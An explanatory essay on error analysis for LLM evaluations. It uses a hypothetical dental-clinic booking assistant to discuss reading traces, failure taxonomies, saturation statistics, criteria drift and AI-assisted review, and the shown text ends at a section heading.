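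Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, tell beginners to note the first failure they see in each trace. This saves time and prevents long conversations from dominating the counts, but the first failure may not be the one that ruined the run. In one run described by Barke and colleagues, an earlier data set listed a failed web search as the cause, although the agent had recovered by opening the file another way. The run became unsalvageable only later, when the agent made up a file path. Barke and colleagues therefore mark every failure first and then pick the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. This matters most for complicated agents. In runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, they marked 295 failures across 44 traces, and 68% of the traces had at least two. In a simpler set of shopping-service tasks, they marked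 52 failures in 39 traces.

For doubtful cases, Jarmak suggests asking whether the later failure could still have happened the way it did if the step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. If not, the step is a plausible starting point. If so, the step is probably a symptom, or the trace doesn't record enough to decide and the reader should leave the case unresolved.

Recording one failure per trace also loses information. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of in a category, such as fruits or things that mothers do. Ten interviews captured 95% of the most prominent items when people listed all they could, but only 53% when the researchers counted just three answers per person. Traces aren't interviews, but limiting the number of failures recorded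 per trace probably has a similar effect. A sensible compromise, which Jarmak also recommends and the clinic uses, is to tag as many failures as seem informative but choose one main failure per trace for the counts.

### Pass or fail

The reader also grades each conversation. Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to a scale from 1 to 5, which many teams use because it seems to hold more information. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and a reader who can't decide can just give a 3. With pass or fail, the reader has to decide, and grading takes less time. Husain adds that companies with a five-point scale end up having to decide which scores are good enough anyway.

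Their argument that a scale needs a larger sample to detect a change is weaker. It is true if the grades are so noisy that the extra points carry almost no information. But if readers used all five points consistently, collapsing the grades into pass and fail would discard information, and the team would need more traces to detect the same improvement. The case for pass or fail depends on how people use scales in practice, which a team could check by having two people grade the same 30 conversations.

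Pass-or-fail grades hide how far off an output was. An appointment ten minutes later than the patient wanted and one a week later both fail. Husain and Shankar suggest splitting a broad quality into several yes-or-no questions. The clinic might ask separately whether the day, the time and the dentist were right, and report how many of the three each booking got right. The person reading the outputs can record harm in a separate column.

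### Grouping and counting

Of the clinic's 100 conversations, 62 pass and 38 fail. The reader now has 38 notes on main failures and groups similar ones. For example, "This Thursday, not next" goes with "offered 10 am, patient had said after work", and "Kept offering slots to a man who asked for a person" goes with "billing dispute, never told the front desk". Jarmak suggests about five to ten groups, each needing a different kind of investigation. A group called "poor answers" would be the largest but would not be useful, because it would mix failures that need different investigations.

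Groups merge and split as the reader works, and their definitions get sharper. Barke and colleagues eventually froze their definitions and went back over the traces they had already labelled, so that the same definitions applied to every trace. The clinic's reader does the same, then counts the traces in each group. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, which are roughly the true rates compatible with each count.

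| Main failure | Conversations out of 100 | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong appointment time | 14 | 9% to 22% |
| Missed handover to staff | 9 | 5% to 16% |
| Unsupported statement about insurance | 7 | 3% to 14% |
| Reply too long for a text message | 5 | 2% to 11% |
| Other | 3 | 1% to 8% |
| **All failures** | **38** | **29% to 48%** |

The ranges are wide, so missed handovers and insurance statements could easily swap ranks in another 100 conversations. The clinic shouldn't give much weight to their order.

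Hardly any of this showed on the dashboard. In all 14 wrong bookings, the assistant offered a slot that was free, booked it and confirmed it politely. The replies matched the calendar, so the faithfulness judge had no grounds to fail them. The helpfulness judge could have detected that the patient had asked for another day, but it graded replies on politeness and clarity. In the nine missed handovers, the assistant said nothing false and stayed friendly. Overlong replies may even have scored higher for thoroughness.

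Only the insurance statements are the kind of fault a faithfulness score is meant to catch, and an average can hide those too. If the judge caught all seven and gave them 0.4, and the other 93 conversations 0.98, the average would be 0.94 (0.07 × 0.4 + 0.93 × 0.98), the figure on the clinic's dashboard.

The calendar check would also have passed all 14 wrong bookings, because the appointments were real but weren't the ones patients had asked for.

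Using a vendor's categories, such as hallucination, toxicity and relevance, would have been quicker, but a booking for the wrong Thursday fits none of them. The booking is relevant and inoffensive, and it appears in the calendar. Even from a well-made list, a team can't tell which categories matter for its own product. Barke and colleagues applied the same nine categories to several kinds of task. Unclear user requests accounted for a third of the failed shopping-service runs and none of the failed Magentic-One runs. Safety rules and access restrictions blocked 20.5% of the Magentic-One runs and none of the shopping ones.

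Published lists of failure modes can still help once a team has started reading outputs. Jarmak says the first version of the project's own taxonomy left out failure modes that dominated its traces, although public taxonomies covered related ones. Comparing a draft taxonomy with a published one takes a few minutes and may prompt a second look at some traces.

Husain describes a real case much like the clinic's. Nurture Boss makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry, and its team gave each conversation a row in a spreadsheet and wrote notes on anything undesirable. A language model drafted categories from the notes, and the team then labelled each row and counted. Three issues made up more than 60% of the problems: awkward conversation flow, failures to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. When users said things like "two weeks from now", the assistant got the date right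 only 33% of the time. The team wrote tests for those cases, and the success rate rose to 95%. The starting figure is rough because the team had annotated only dozens of conversations when the pattern emerged, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large change. Husain doesn't claim that the date problem would have gone unnoticed without this analysis.

### When to stop reading

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend starting with about 100 varied traces and reading the first 30 without help from AI. The team then continues until more traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing the existing ones. Strick van Linschoten reports that Husain told the class there was no reason for choosing 100, which was a "magic number" to get people started.

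Saturation, another term borrowed from grounded theory, is the point at which new traces stop adding anything. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* attributes the term to Glaser and Strauss's 1967 book, where it meant that further data no longer helped to develop a category in the theory. Researchers later broadened it to mean that new data add little or no new information, and *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) found that they use it inconsistently.

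Some researchers set a stopping rule in advance. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one in which researchers conduct a fixed number of interviews, say ten, then continue until three more in a row produce nothing new. For *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws left by coding agents, the researchers stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes.

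What such a rule guarantees depends on how common the failures are. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True frequency of the failure | Chance of seeing it in 30 traces | In 100 | In 300 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
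| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A failure that affects one patient in twenty will almost certainly appear in a hundred traces, but one that affects one patient in a hundred has a 37% chance of not appearing. The rule of two empty batches of 50 therefore has the same 37% chance of missing a 1% failure that nobody has noticed yet.

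These figures assume that the reader recognizes the failure when it appears, but Yan warns that tired annotators can miss up to half of the defects. At that rate, a 2% failure is as hard to find as a 1% failure would be for a reader who misses nothing, and the chance of catching it in 100 traces drops from 87% to 63%.

Finding no failures of a given kind is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose none of the clinic's 100 conversations contains dangerous medical advice. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding none (0.97^100 is 0.048), so at the usual 95% confidence level the clinic can't rule out rates below about 3%. Dividing three by the number of traces gives a good approximation of this limit. If the clinic has 200 conversations a week, a 3% rate would mean six patients a week get dangerous advice.

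*(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (Van Rijnsoever, 2017) supports this with simulations of interview research. It used artificial populations to measure how many sources a researcher would have to consult to see every code at least once. That number depended more on how likely each code was to appear than on how many codes there were. By that logic, a product with a few rare faults can take more reading than one with many common faults. When codes were rare, choosing each new source for what it was likely to add was much faster than picking at random, but the researcher saw each code fewer times. A team that samples this way will have a longer list of failure modes and fewer examples of each.

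The clinic can roughly estimate the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure by using a method that the statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised. It divides the number of failure types that have come up exactly once by the number of traces. The clinic's three "other" failures are each of a type seen only once: a reply in English to a message in Portuguese, an appointment under a sister's name, and a conversation that the assistant abandoned halfway. The chance is therefore about 3%. Another 100 conversations would probably turn up a few more types, so the clinic hasn't reached saturation, even if the last dozen brought no surprises.

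Reading more random conversations is a slow way to find rare, severe failures. Husain and Shankar recommend searching for signs that tend to accompany them, such as an odd sequence of tool calls, repeated retries or a known kind of request. The clinic most fears that the assistant will treat an emergency as a routine booking, so the team searches its archive of 4,000 conversations for words like "swollen" and "bleeding" and reads all 60 matches. In 12 of them, the assistant offered a patient with urgent symptoms an ordinary appointment and told nobody. That is 0.3% of the archive, and the true figure may be higher, since patients can describe an emergency in words the search didn't include. At 0.3%, a random sample of 100 had only a 26% chance of containing even one such conversation, and the clinic's sample contained none.

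### Choosing what to fix

A ranking by frequency puts wrong appointment times first and omits overlooked emergencies. Jarmak weighs the counts against the harm each failure causes. Based on the clinic's figures, 200 conversations a week would produce about 28 wrong bookings, each of which may mean a wasted trip and an empty chair. There would also be 14 unsupported statements about insurance, some of which will leave a patient with an unexpected bill. An overlooked emergency happens roughly once every two weeks but could put someone in hospital, so it goes to the top of the list.

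The clinic could rank failures by multiplying each one's frequency by a severity score, but this is less rigorous than it looks because the order depends heavily on the scores somebody picked. Wrong bookings rank first if an overlooked emergency is scored as 20 times as bad, but second if it is scored as 100 times as bad. It is more honest to argue about the harms directly.

Ease of repair also affects which failures to fix first. Overlong replies do little damage, but they may occur simply because nobody told the assistant to keep its messages short. Husain and Shankar advise fixing gaps like that immediately, before building an evaluator for them.

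Until now, the team has not needed to know why the assistant books the wrong Thursday. Perhaps its instructions don't include today's date. If they do, the model may misunderstand "a week on Thursday", or the calendar may return slots for the wrong week. Each cause needs a different repair, so a team that had settled on "model can't do dates" might pay for a stronger model and still have the problem. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) relays a way to narrow down the cause by reproducing the failure in the shortest conversation that still shows it. The clinic can send the single message "Can I come a week on Thursday?" 20 times with today's date in the instructions and 20 times without. If the bookings are right only with the date, the repair is to add a line with today's date to the instructions.

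## Why grading standards change as people grade

Before the clinic's assistant went live, the practice manager wrote a rule for grading it: the assistant must hand over to staff whenever a patient mentions pain. After the error analysis, the manager searches the archive for words such as "pain" and "hurt" and reads 50 of the matches. In 31 of them, the patient didn't need staff and was only asking whether a filling would hurt, or mentioning a toothache that had gone away. The rule also didn't cover four of the 12 overlooked emergencies, in which the patient described swelling or bleeding without mentioning pain, so the assistant didn't break it by offering an ordinary appointment.

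The manager rewrites the rule. The assistant must now hand over when a patient is currently in pain or reports swelling, bleeding or an injury, however they word it, and must otherwise carry on with the booking. In the 50 conversations, it had handed over 14 of the 19 patients who were in pain and 4 of the other 31. It therefore passed 18 conversations (36%) under the old rule and passes 41 (82%) under the new one, for the same replies. If the manager applied the new rule only to new conversations, the dashboard would show a large improvement even if the assistant had not improved.

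This is criteria drift, a change in standards that comes from grading. The manager's revision looks like an improvement, but standards can also change for worse reasons, or seem to change when people are only grading inconsistently.

### The study that named criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners write automatic checks for a small task. A model had listed up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. It was instructed not to extract hashtags as entities. The participants thought aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. In this tool, a second model suggests criteria and drafts checks while the user grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

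Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that the entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

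Similarly, one participant rethought what the rule against hashtags meant after seeing some outputs repeat "#Nike" from the tweet and others write "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two others interpreted the same rule differently. One didn't want Nike in the list at all if it came from a hashtag, while the other wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and so matched only the second person's grades.

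One of the two people with the proper-noun rule twice failed an output that they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. Although consistency is normally good in labelling, these grades no longer reflected what the grader believed, and an evaluator tuned to them would learn a standard the grader had abandoned. Going back to change the old grades is a better way to be consistent, and several participants did so.

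Nine people are too few to show how common drift is. Even if they were a random sample of practitioners, the true share who drift could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. They weren't, because they had answered a Twitter post for people interested in the question in the paper's title.

Some of the "drift" was probably participants correcting criteria they hadn't written. All nine used criteria that GPT-4 had suggested, deleting some and adding one or two of their own. Most also graded a task that the researchers had chosen, with no users to say what a good answer was.

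But experts working in their own field also change their criteria. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. The dietitians, who had 12 years' experience on average, wrote no criteria about whether the answer was understandable before reading the outputs, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an output recommended them. The interviewers had asked everyone to refine or add criteria at the second stage, which may explain some of the additions but not why they were so different in kind.

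### Grading without criteria

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were.

People can start grading without criteria because they can often tell that an output is bad before they can say why. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people 50 patients' messages to a hospital intake chatbot, with its replies, and asked them to write criteria for the replies. They could easily pick out the poor replies but found it hard to explain what was wrong with them. One person was sure that a reply containing "it sucks" was unacceptable but couldn't turn the objection into a rule. People seem to reach a rough verdict first, then a reason, then a criterion, which changes their later verdicts. This is a good argument for open coding, in which graders write down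 their reasons in free-form notes before anyone has to write a rule.

A drawback of this order is that people give their first grades when their standards are least developed. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The two participants who graded first were glad they did, and one of them found rules that weren't in the prompt. Teachers have the same problem. According to Shankar and colleagues, instructors often update a rubric to reflect common mistakes as they grade assignments, then regrade the earlier ones.

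More grading doesn't settle every disagreement. One person in the intake study wanted the chatbot to skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well", while two others valued them as empathy. All three had seen the same replies but wanted different things from the product, so someone with the authority would have to choose.

### Whether criteria ever settle

Shankar and colleagues also argue that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs, and they suspect that criteria may never fully settle. They doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because their participants were adapting them to the particular outputs in front of them. New outputs would presumably prompt new changes. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep arriving and the standards are never final.

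Although criteria depend on outputs, they may still settle. If the product and its users stay much the same, each new batch of outputs should hold fewer surprises, and graders should revise their criteria less often. The clinic estimated that its next conversation had about a 3% chance of revealing a new kind of failure, and not every new failure needs a new criterion. A booking assistant also handles a much narrower range of cases than a court does. But Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the system, such as a new model, can cause criteria to drift again. Criteria probably settle for a while, then change when the product changes.

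The study can't settle the matter. Nobody graded for more than 40 minutes, only three of the nine participants either started a second round of criteria or stopped because they were satisfied or tired, and the researchers didn't follow anyone afterwards. They acknowledge that participants had too little time to repeat the process many times, and that the study didn't cover products in live use.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a longer study. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks inside a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team drafted criteria from published advice and brought in teaching experts, two at a time, for three 90-minute workshops. The experts made the wording of the criteria more descriptive. When they compared their views with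 an LLM judge's scores, they clarified terms, adjusted scales and added context. They made no major structural changes to the criteria after using the chatbot themselves.

Criteria may appear settled simply because they are inconvenient to change. The experts made only minor edits, and the researchers say this was because the experts couldn't immediately see how an edit would change the judge's scores. EvalGen also made criteria hard to change, since a participant who thought of a new one while grading had to finish the whole process and start another.

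A proper test would follow the same graders on a live product for several months and count the times they revised a criterion per hundred outputs. If the revisions stopped between model updates, the strong claim would be wrong.

### How much is drift and how much is noise

A person who grades the same output differently a month later may have a new standard or may just be inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried to measure such changes among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven research ideas in their own field, six written by AI and one taken from a recent human-written paper. After a median of 23 days, they rated a second set of seven. Both sets included the human-written idea by design, though participants were not told in advance. On average, nearly three of the six AI-written ideas also appeared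 in both. Participants scored each idea overall from 0 to 10 and also rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual researchers' scores changed much more than the average did. The reliability of the overall score, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.59 (plausible range 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly and 0 that the first score did not help predict the second. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the change was more than measurement error.

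Zhang and colleagues worked out how much each quality counted towards the overall score and found no significant change in these weights between the two rounds. The researchers seem to have kept caring about the same qualities but been inconsistent in rating a given idea on them. Their ratings of clarity were among the least repeatable.

The paper's title says that judgment drifts, but its data fit noise at least as well. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a common shift of 0.44 would account for only about 4% of the squared movement in scores. The other 96% is a mixture of personal drift and inconsistency, and one human-written idea per person isn't enough to separate them. Someone who went from 4 to 7 might have become more lenient in general, changed their mind about that idea, or answered carelessly on one of the two days. Ten repeated ideas would have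 helped, because a rise of about three points on all ten would have shown that the person had become more lenient, while five rises and five falls would have shown inconsistency. The AI-written ideas that came up twice might offer a clue, but the study measured reliability on the human-written one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a team tunes an AI system to people's first ratings. They fitted an LLM judge to the first-round ratings and used it to pick the AI-written ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score of the unchanged human idea had also risen. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the second set scored 0.16 points lower than the first. They conclude that the improvement was transient.

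That conclusion is too strong. The interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes zero but also includes the whole original gain. Subtracting one noisy rating per person makes for a noisy correction. What the result does show is that the raw gain was poor evidence of progress, because an idea that nobody had touched gained at least as much. Without that repeated idea, the authors would have had no reason to doubt the gain. (A later section describes how a product team can regrade a fixed set of outputs for the same purpose.)

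Better evidence that standards really change predates language models. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) studied people labeling training data, for example by marking emails as spam. They called changes in a person's idea of the category "concept evolution", and these changes lead to inconsistent labels.

The slides *better machine learning through data* report an experiment on how common this is. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so about 37 pages changed. For six of the nine, the changes were significantly lopsided. If there were just two labels, careless labelling would move about as many pages from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", so a split of 25 to 12 would be unlikely. If all nine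 had merely been careless, fewer than one of them would be expected to show changes this lopsided.

At least some graders, then, shift in a consistent direction over a month. This doesn't show whether their second standard was better than their first. The pattern also may not carry over to harder judgments, such as rating research ideas, where noise could hide it.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy was to let people group and tag items within the broad categories, so that a labeller could see earlier decisions and revise a whole group together. People labelled more consistently this way. The clinic's manager could similarly keep a group called "asks whether treatment will hurt" and decide about all of those conversations at once.

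### Four reasons a standard changes

The manager might have changed the pain rule for any of four reasons, and not all of them would justify a new rule.

The first reason is that people learn from outputs. The manager hadn't thought of patients who ask whether a filling will hurt, and learned from reading their messages that a handover would waste their time and the receptionist's. This is a legitimate reason to change the standard, because what the manager learned about patients would still be true if the clinic used a different model. The old grades were wrong by the clinic's own aims, so the manager should redo them.

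Standards also change when graders lower them to suit the model. Suppose the assistant often gives patients in pain the clinic's phone number instead of alerting staff. The first such reply seems like a clear failure, but by the twentieth the manager has got used to them and starts to let them pass. The manager has learned nothing new about what patients need, and patients in pain still have to call the clinic themselves.

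Lowering a standard can look the same as learning what the standard should be. When Shankar and colleagues' participants went from requiring that "all" entities be proper nouns to requiring that "most" be, they may have realized that a reader of the list wouldn't mind an occasional common noun, or they may have given up on a rule that the model kept breaking. Shankar and colleagues describe them as reinterpreting criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", which fits both explanations, and the study had no real users to ask.

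Szymanski and colleagues raise the same doubt about the dietitians and teachers in their study. They ask whether such changes are drift or something closer to overfitting, where a trained model matches its examples too closely. After reading the outputs, experts, lay people and language models all began to write criteria about features of those particular outputs. For example, one output opened by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required every answer to give its verdict straight away. The rule may be good, but different outputs might have led to a different one.

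Graders can also lower their standards without deciding to, in ways they would not defend. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and tidy structure, and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. They also merged separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, into a general impression. The researchers changed both the tasks and the grading forms between rounds, so the evaluators' behavior can't be attributed to fatigue alone.

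To tell learning from lowering its standards, a team can ask whether it would still want the new rule if the model could easily meet the old one. The clinic would still want the assistant to answer questions about fillings without a handover, but it would no longer want the phone number to count as a pass. If the team decides to launch with that weakness anyway, it can keep the criterion and accept a lower pass rate, which at least keeps the shortfall visible.

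The third reason is a new requirement. If the clinic hires a dentist to take urgent calls in the evening, the rule has to say where handovers go after six o'clock. This isn't criteria drift, because the rule would have changed even if nobody had graded a conversation. The change is legitimate, and the old grades remain correct for the old service, but the team shouldn't plot them on the same line as the new ones. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company and heard that such changes are routine (*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2024). Early in a project, the client mostly wants to know whether the system can give correct answers, and style comes later. Once the product is in use, attention moves to monitoring and user feedback.

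The last is random inconsistency. The manager fails a conversation on Monday and passes the same one on Friday, without having learned anything in between. The manager's standard hasn't changed, so the rule shouldn't either, although its wording may need to be clearer. But the manager may mistake the Friday verdict for an insight and edit the rule to match it. Judging by the Duke figures, a single changed verdict on a difficult case is weak evidence that the standard has changed.

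People often revise their grading standards for several reasons at once, and they don't always know why they changed their minds. The manager can make the reasons easier to separate by recording the date of each revision, the conversation that prompted it and the reason in one sentence. A colleague can check a reason like "Patients asking about fillings don't need staff", but "It nearly always does this" is a warning sign that the manager may have changed the standard to match the product's usual output.

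### Criteria before or after reading

Criteria drift matters to the dispute over eval-driven development. If people discover their standards by reading outputs, an evaluator written before the product exists will apply a standard that they are likely to abandon. One practitioner interviewed by Pan and colleagues struggled to describe a standard for headlines without seeing any, but the researchers' tool required criteria before it would show outputs.

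Those who write tests first can reply that early criteria are provisional. A wrong rule is still useful if it gives people something definite to disagree with. The clinic's first pain rule was poor, but it led the manager to look up conversations about pain and notice where the rule failed. People can also write some criteria, such as the one behind the calendar check, almost without reading outputs.

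Szymanski and colleagues go further and argue that experts should write criteria before they see any outputs, because the outputs influence what they write. Before reading, the dietitians drew on professional knowledge, setting limits for added sugar, minimum amounts of protein and safe rates of weight loss. After reading, they focused more on format and readability, and wrote fewer criteria on some of the earlier themes. For example, the average number of criteria each dietitian wrote about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Outputs can cause this shift even when they aren't wrong, by drawing attention to something else.

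The fall in numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second count covers only criteria that people added or refined, and a dietitian who was satisfied with an earlier criterion had no need to write it again. The authors also didn't test whether writing criteria in advance leads to more reliable grades, and they note that nobody has tried their recommended workflow in practice. They do offer a precedent from education, where the standard advice is to write a rubric before looking at students' work. That advice is consistent with teachers revising their rubrics partway through grading only if the first rubric is meant to be revised.

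Szymanski and colleagues recommend much the same thing, since they want experts to return to review outputs after writing their first criteria. Both sides could probably agree on a sequence. The clinic's dentist, who knows which symptoms are urgent, writes a short list before reading anything. The team then reads conversations with an open mind, as Husain and Shankar advise, and only afterwards compares its notes with the list. Where the two differ, the dated list helps the team tell whether it has learned something or merely got used to the assistant. Without the list, a standard could slip a little each month and nobody could tell when the change began.

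Early criteria are provisional only if people revisit them. People are less likely to do so after spending weeks building an LLM judge around the first version, which is a reason to make early evaluators quick to build.

### A tool built around drift

Some researchers have tried to build software that makes revision easy. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool for scoring text records such as essays or patient notes. The user starts by describing the task and the range of scores, and doesn't have to supply criteria. A language model then compares pairs of records, picks which one in each pair should score higher, and generates reasons for the choice. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria and finds the set of scores that contradicts the fewest comparisons. It also derives readable rules, such as one that assigns a 3 to patients with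 a certain combination of symptoms.

The user can then correct almost any part of this. Dragging a patient from 1 to 3 fixes that patient's score, and Attune recalculates the others and updates the rules. The user can also edit a rule, add or delete a criterion, or ask for a different spread of scores. Attune therefore applies a changed standard to old records as well as new ones, which the clinic's manager had to do by hand.

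Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with ordinary scoring prompts on three sets of records that people had already scored. Both methods received the same feedback, which was used to improve the ordinary prompts automatically. The table shows how often each method gave exactly the right score, with the prompt first and Attune second.

| Feedback given to both methods | 86 simulated emergency patients, scored 1–4 | 500 essays, scored 1–6 | 500 shop products, scored 0–2 |
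|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 54% / 56% |
| One example for each score | 46% / 63% | 31% / 43% | 54% / 57% |
| The correct spread of scores | 44% / 58% | 46% / 61% | 52% / 64% |
| Written scoring rules | 78% / 86% | 41% / 58% | 56% / 62% |

Attune was more accurate every time, by 2 to 24 percentage points. For the emergency patients, though, having written rules mattered more than using Attune. An ordinary prompt with written rules scored 78%, well above Attune's best score without them. Attune also requires a lot of computation, since its formula calls for about 62,600 model comparisons to score 500 records.

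More importantly, the comparison doesn't test whether Attune helps with drift. The correct scores were fixed in advance, so the figures measure how well each method reproduces a settled standard. To test whether Attune helps with drift, researchers would need to study people whose standards were still changing and check whether they ended up with better ones.

The authors watched eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation use the tool for 35 to 40 minutes each. Some learned from the records as Shankar and colleagues had described. An emergency surgeon, for instance, added age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. But the experts mostly checked the list of criteria once, near the start, and rarely went back to it. They spent the rest of the session adjusting how the criteria turned into scores. On average, they rated both the quality of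 the scoring and their sense of control at 4 out of 5, but they had no other tool to compare it with.

Perhaps the list needed no more work, as most of the experts said. Or a list that looks finished may discourage people from asking what is missing. That would matter because Attune can only propose criteria for qualities that show up in the records it compares. The clinic's random sample of 100 conversations contained no overlooked emergencies, so Attune would have had no basis for proposing a criterion about them from that sample.

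## How much of the reading an AI can do

A person would need 40 hours to read the clinic's archive of 4,000 conversations at 36 seconds each, the pace Strick van Linschoten gives. The clinic's team has read about 200. A language model could read the rest overnight. Reading involves choosing which conversations to open, finding more cases of a known failure, sorting notes into groups, noticing failures that nobody has described yet, and deciding what counts as a failure. Models can already do much of the choosing, searching and sorting, but people disagree about whether a model can be trusted to notice new failures, and even more about whether it can decide what counts as one.

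### How the advice has moved

In July 2025 Husain and Shankar told teams to review at least 100 traces themselves. They said that once a person had written notes on 30 to 50 of them, a model could propose groups for the notes and suggest which groups applied to later traces. They warned against letting a model write the first notes, approve its own groups, find root causes, or label the data used to test an LLM judge.

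In guidance revised in September 2026, Husain and Shankar recommend that a person read at least 30 traces by hand and take notes on the failures. An agent then searches the rest of a pool of about 100 traces for likely cases of those failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Human reading has fallen less than one might infer from those numbers. Husain and Shankar still recommend reviewing a total of at least 100 traces, and more if the team is still learning from them, but after the first 30 the agent directs the person's attention. They give no measurements to support the 30. A sample that small will probably miss several of the rarer failures, so the agent's first list will omit them too.

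### The Error Discovery tool

Husain and Shankar also publish instructions for having a coding agent, such as Claude Code, run this procedure. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), they write that commercial tools nudge people towards ready-made metrics and full automation before those people have looked at their data. Husain and Shankar's own tool for reading traces is called Error Discovery, and ai-evals-course's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026) divides a session with it into five phases.

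In the first four, the agent studies the data, designs a page for reading it, builds the page and selects the first traces. For a varied selection, it clusters the traces and takes examples from each cluster. The fifth phase is a loop:

1. The person reads a trace and writes a note, which the page saves to a file that the agent is watching.
2. The agent updates its list of failure modes to take account of the note.
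3. If the note describes a new pattern, the agent checks earlier records for it, as Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes.
4. The agent picks the next trace, looking either for a similar case or for a different kind of failure.

Suppose the clinic's manager reads a twelfth conversation and writes, "Offered this Thursday, patient wanted the one after." The agent adds a category for wrong dates and rereads the first 11 conversations. It finds a wrong date in one where the manager had complained only about a long reply. The agent might then show the manager a conversation in which a patient wrote "not this Friday, the next", or one from a cluster that nobody has opened.

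The last step borrows from active learning, in which a machine-learning system asks a person to label the examples that would help it most. A fortieth example of the wrong-Thursday error would teach the agent very little. The third step helps with criteria drift because when the manager thinks of a new category, the agent applies it to conversations the manager has already read. The clinic still needs its random sample to estimate how common each failure is, because the agent picks the traces.

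### Searching and sorting

Letting a model cluster traces carries little risk, because the clusters don't grade anything and a bad one just wastes some reading time. But it may not help much, because a program that groups conversations by content will put those that end in a booking for the wrong Thursday with those that end in the right booking, since they look almost the same. Clusters are better at showing the variety of patients' requests than at separating good replies from bad ones.

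Searching is a more valuable use of an AI. The clinic's keyword search for overlooked emergencies found 12. Suppose an agent is given a written description of the failure, reads all 4,000 conversations and flags 45, and the manager accepts 19, including the original 12. One of the seven new ones contains the phrase "my face has gone hard on one side", which includes none of the search words. The estimated rate rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.5%, or about one overlooked emergency a week.

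Accepting and rejecting the agent's suggestions shows the manager how often it raises a false alarm, but not how many emergencies it missed. Emergencies are so rare that reading a sample of the conversations it didn't flag is a poor way to check for missed ones. If the manager read 300 of them and found no emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 40 conversations in the archive. A better test is to keep the 12 known cases out of the agent's instructions and see how many it finds. If it finds all 12, the clinic can be 95% confident that it catches at least 78% of cases like them (0.78^12 is about 0.05). However, those 12 came from a keyword search, so they may be easier to find than other emergencies.

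Grouping notes is the easiest job to supervise, since the manager can check in a few minutes how a model has sorted 38 notes. Husain and Shankar give two examples of mistakes to look for. A model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different repairs, or put repeated complaints about lag in a general performance group, where they are easy to miss. These examples are illustrations, not test results. A current model would probably avoid both mistakes if told to group the notes by the repair they need, but the manager still has to know which repairs are possible.

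### Noticing failures that nobody has described

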